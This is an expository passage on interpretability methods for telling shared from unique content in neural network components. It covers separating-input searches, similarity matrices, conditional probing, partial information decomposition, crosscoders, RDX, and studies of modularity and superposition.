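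A more direct test is to look for two inputs that give A the same response and B different ones. In the linear example, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) both leave A at 0, while B gives 1 and −1, so B must carry something that A lacks. However, an input found by separating the two responses can still contain shared content. The input that raises A most while B stays at 0 is (1, 2, −1)/√6, which includes some of the shared feature because the negative *q* cancels it in B.

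"Unique" content is hard to define when the components are whole layers. Peng and colleagues found images that separate the layers of InceptionV1, but a later layer of a feedforward network has no information about the image that an earlier one lacks. Calling content "unique" to the later layer can therefore mean only that it is more prominent there or easier to read from that layer, which is a weaker claim than saying the earlier layer lacks it.

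### What a failed search leaves open

Besides stopping too early or lacking a suitable generator, a search can fail for reasons that have to do with the components.

The unique part of a response may be small. If A = 10*s* + *p* and B = 10*s* + *q*, both responses can reach about 10, but the best separating input gives only 0.71 and −0.71. Almost any sensible threshold would reject that input. The unique part can still matter, because a later neuron that computes A − B would respond only to *p* − *q*.

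Features that can be present or absent but never negative cause a different failure. If A = *s* and B = *s* + *q*, no input can make A high and B low, because B always responds at least as strongly as A. The search can reveal *q* only by looking for inputs that make B high and A low.

A score that averages a layer's responses can hide their content. If one neuron responds with *p* and another with −*p*, their average is zero whatever *p* is.

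Low agreement between two similarity matrices needs the same caution, because a narrow set of inputs can produce it. Suppose that two components agree about which images are similar, but each matrix also contains some independent variation, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a varied set of images, the true similarities might have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two matrices then correlate at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.01), or 0.94. If the images all resemble one another to about the same degree, the true similarities might have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the correlation drops to 0.2 even though the components haven't changed. A narrow set of images could therefore account for part of the separation between the patterns of V1 and V4. A search could guard against this by rejecting any batch whose similarities vary too little within either component.

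### Comparing components on existing inputs

Several methods address the question of shared and unique content without generating anything.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity on a fixed set | Whether two components treat the same inputs as similar |
| Conditional probing | How much one component helps to predict a named property when the other is already available |
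| Partial information decomposition | How much information about a named target two components share, hold alone, or give only together |
| Shared dictionary (crosscoder) | Which features appear in the responses of both models, and which in only one |
| Representational Difference Explanations | Which inputs are close together in one representation and far apart in the other |

The similarity comparison is the simplest and needs no labels. Its result depends on the input set and on whatever causes most of the variation in the responses, so small unique features hardly affect it.

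*Conditional probing* (2021) asks about a named property. To find out what B adds to A, the researcher trains one probe on A's responses, with zeros in place of B's, and another on both. The result is the difference between their losses:

gain from B = loss(A) − loss(A and B)

An older approach, baselined probing, trains separate probes on A and B and subtracts one loss from the other. Suppose each component alone gives a loss of 0.5 and the two together give 0.2. Baselined probing gives a difference of zero, as though B added nothing to A. Conditional probing gives 0.3, the drop in loss when B is added to A. Conditional probing measures only information that the chosen kind of probe can use, which helps when comparing layers. A later layer can't add information in the strict sense, but it can let a linear probe read a property that such a probe couldn't read from the earlier layer.

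The gain still combines unique information with synergistic information, which the components reveal only together. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) illustrates both with a target made of three bits, *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and *Z*₃. The first component holds *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and a copy of *Z*₃ that a random bit *N* either flips or leaves alone. The second holds *Z*₂ and *N*. *Z*₁ is therefore unique to the first component, and *Z*₂ is redundant because both components hold it. *Z*₃ is synergistic because recovering it requires both the altered copy and *N*. By the measure that conditional probing uses, the first component adds two bits to the second, *Z*₁ and *Z*₃, but only *Z*₁ is unique.

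Partial information decomposition tries to measure four amounts: what component A holds alone, what component B holds alone, what they share, and what they give only together. Ordinary information theory supplies only three equations, for what A reveals, what B reveals, and what both reveal. As *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains, the researcher has to add a definition of redundancy to solve them. Different definitions can divide the same data differently, so the amount counted as shared depends partly on the definition. The method also needs good estimates of joint probabilities, which are hard to get for components with hundreds of numbers.

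A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that computes one set of features from the responses of two models, then reconstructs each model's responses with a separate set of directions. It needs no labels or named target. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, researchers count the feature as exclusive to the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version by scoring each feature from 0 (only the base model uses it) to 1 (only the chat model uses it). Features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared, and those above 0.9 count as exclusive to the chat model.

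These labels can be wrong in either direction. In the same study, most of the "chat-only" features from one common way of training crosscoders were affected by training artefacts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points to the opposite bias: training rewards a feature for reducing both models' errors at once, so it favours shared features over exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many "shared" features whose directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, and concludes that the crosscoder overestimates what is shared. The low similarity may not show this, because unless one model started from the other's weights, their neurons have no common order, and even a truly shared feature could point in unrelated directions.

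The closest of these methods to a separating search is RDX, which Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, built to show people how two representations differ. It looks for groups of existing images that are close together in A and far apart in B:

1. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance, once in A and once in B.
2. It subtracts the rank in B from the rank in A and divides by the smaller of the two. A pair ranked 500th in A and 600th in B scores −0.2, while a pair ranked 1st and 101st scores −100. Differences between near neighbours therefore count for much more. A tanh function then limits the extremes.
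3. It clusters the images so that pairs with strongly negative scores end up together, and shows a small grid from each cluster.

One test compared two stages in the training of a small network that recognises the digits 3, 5 and 8, with accuracies of 94% and 98%. Grids of the images that most activate the network's main features were nearly identical for both stages. The RDX grids showed oddly written digits that the network treated as similar at the earlier stage and kept apart at the later one. In another test, Kondapaneni and colleagues described photographs of birds by 112 concept scores, deleted the score for spotted wings, and compared the two versions. RDX correctly returned a grid that mixed spotted and unspotted wings.

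These planted differences are better evidence than the method's numerical score, which is the share of pairs in a grid that are closer in one representation than in the other. RDX chooses its grids by nearly the same criterion, so it should score higher than other methods. It can't show a difference that no image in the collection reveals, or a property such as roundness that varies gradually across many kinds of image.

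### The choice of component can decide the answer

The researcher chooses the components, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows this by removing parts of a network's responses instead of searching for inputs.

One set of networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Saha and colleagues learned a linear map that rewrites the 256 responses as a motion part, a colour part and a remainder. They set one part to zero at every time step and converted the result back into responses. They looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part harms one task and spares another, and removing a second part does the reverse. Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with a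 minimum of zero.

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the average unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives a score of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. In the last row, removing the remainder harms both tasks about equally, so the remainder contains or supports something that both tasks use.

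Their main result comes from networks trained on 11 tasks. One pair of tasks has no computation in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In a network whose neurons use the tanh function, the score depended on what counted as a part:

- 0.00 for sets of neurons chosen by how much each task varied them, and 0.08 for sets chosen by a learned search
- 0.37 for directions found by rotating the space of responses
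- 0.47 for directions found by a general linear map, which can also stretch the space

Someone who studied only neurons would conclude that this network mixes the two tasks completely. In a network whose activation function was softplus, a smoothed ReLU, sets of neurons already scored 0.59.

A flexible enough map might separate anything, so Saha and colleagues compared their maps with controls. On the motion and colour networks, the real maps scored 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps learned from shuffled answers. Overlapping tasks also stayed together. When one task was the same as the other with a delay added, the best linear score in the tanh network was 0.000. The maps therefore find real structure, but only for pairs of functions that someone has specified.

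To separate content (what the picture shows) from style in image networks, the map was trained on photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings. In the vision transformer Swin-B, the 99 nearest neighbours of a test image in the style part shared its style 16 times as often as the 99 nearest in the content part. The ratio was 7 when a rotation defined the parts and 1.1 when sets of neurons did. Content didn't separate from category in the same way. With redrawn handwritten digits, the content part found images of the same digit better than the part trained to do so. This failure is reassuring because an image's exact content determines its category, so no part can hold all of the content and exclude the category.

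The image results are weaker evidence than those from the recurrent networks because nobody removed the content part to see whether object recognition got worse. Style was also hard to separate in the ResNet family.

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can also be misleading. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider networks that represent the same features but mix them differently. ("Alignment" here means similarity between networks, not the aligning of inputs.) If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes *n* features equally in each neuron, the best-matched pair of neurons correlates at only 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for three features.

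In another of their examples, the neurons of one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those of the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The first neuron of one network responds to features 1 and 2, and the first neuron of the other responds to features 2 and 3. This is the linear example again, with feature 2 as *s*. A separating search would correctly find that feature 1 is unique to one neuron and feature 3 to the other, but this wouldn't mean that the networks differ in content, because both contain every feature.

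Longon and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders reveal the hidden similarity. They trained pairs of image networks that differed only in their random start, then matched autoencoder features instead of neurons. The features matched better than the neurons did in a late layer of ResNet-50 and in both layers tested in a vision transformer, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet-50. Using the features also improved predictions of human brain responses, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new representations instead of recovering the original features.

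A linear map can separate functions that the neurons of one network mix. It can also remove differences between two networks that come only from how their responses are arranged, and RDX has an optional first step that does this. Researchers who claim that content is unique therefore need to specify the kind of component they mean and the transformations they allowed. Even for a single pair of areas, V1 and V4, comparing average responses identified different features than comparing patterns of response.

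### Evidence that would support a claim of unique content

Suppose a search produces images of fine texture, which drive A and suppress B. The hypothesis is that A represents texture and B doesn't.

The next step is to change the texture in many ordinary images, leave the shapes alone, and measure both components. A's response should change in the same way whatever the image shows, and B's should hardly change. Changing something else by a similar amount, such as the colour, shows whether A responds to any change. Saha and colleagues used a similar approach, with pictures such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The content part of the responses grouped the pictures by shape, and the style part grouped them by texture. But images with similar textures were easy to find from either part, which the researchers attributed partly to the test being easy. It could also be because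 the content part still holds some texture information.

A claim that a texture is unique to A implies that B doesn't represent it, but a low response from B doesn't show this. B's response might fall when the texture is present, as it would if B = −A. If B is a layer, its pattern of responses might change while their average stays low. So the researcher should also train a probe to read the texture from all of B's responses. If the probe succeeds, the texture isn't unique to A, though it may be more prominent there.

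The search should then run again with a second generator, preferably one trained on different images. A claim about a type of network, rather than one trained copy, also needs tests on other trained copies.

None of this shows that the network uses the texture in A. Testing that requires ablation. If it does, removing the texture directions from A should harm whatever depends on texture and spare the rest, with random directions as the control, as in amnesic probing. It is hard to know how much to remove. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for the colour. Each explained about three quarters of the variation, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An ablation that does no harm may therefore have removed too little.

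Removing information about a texture from one component may leave a second copy in another. If components A and B belong to the same layer, the researcher can check for this by removing the information from A alone, from B alone and from both. If the network performs worse only when it is removed from both, A and B hold the same usable content, even if a search can find inputs to which they respond very differently.
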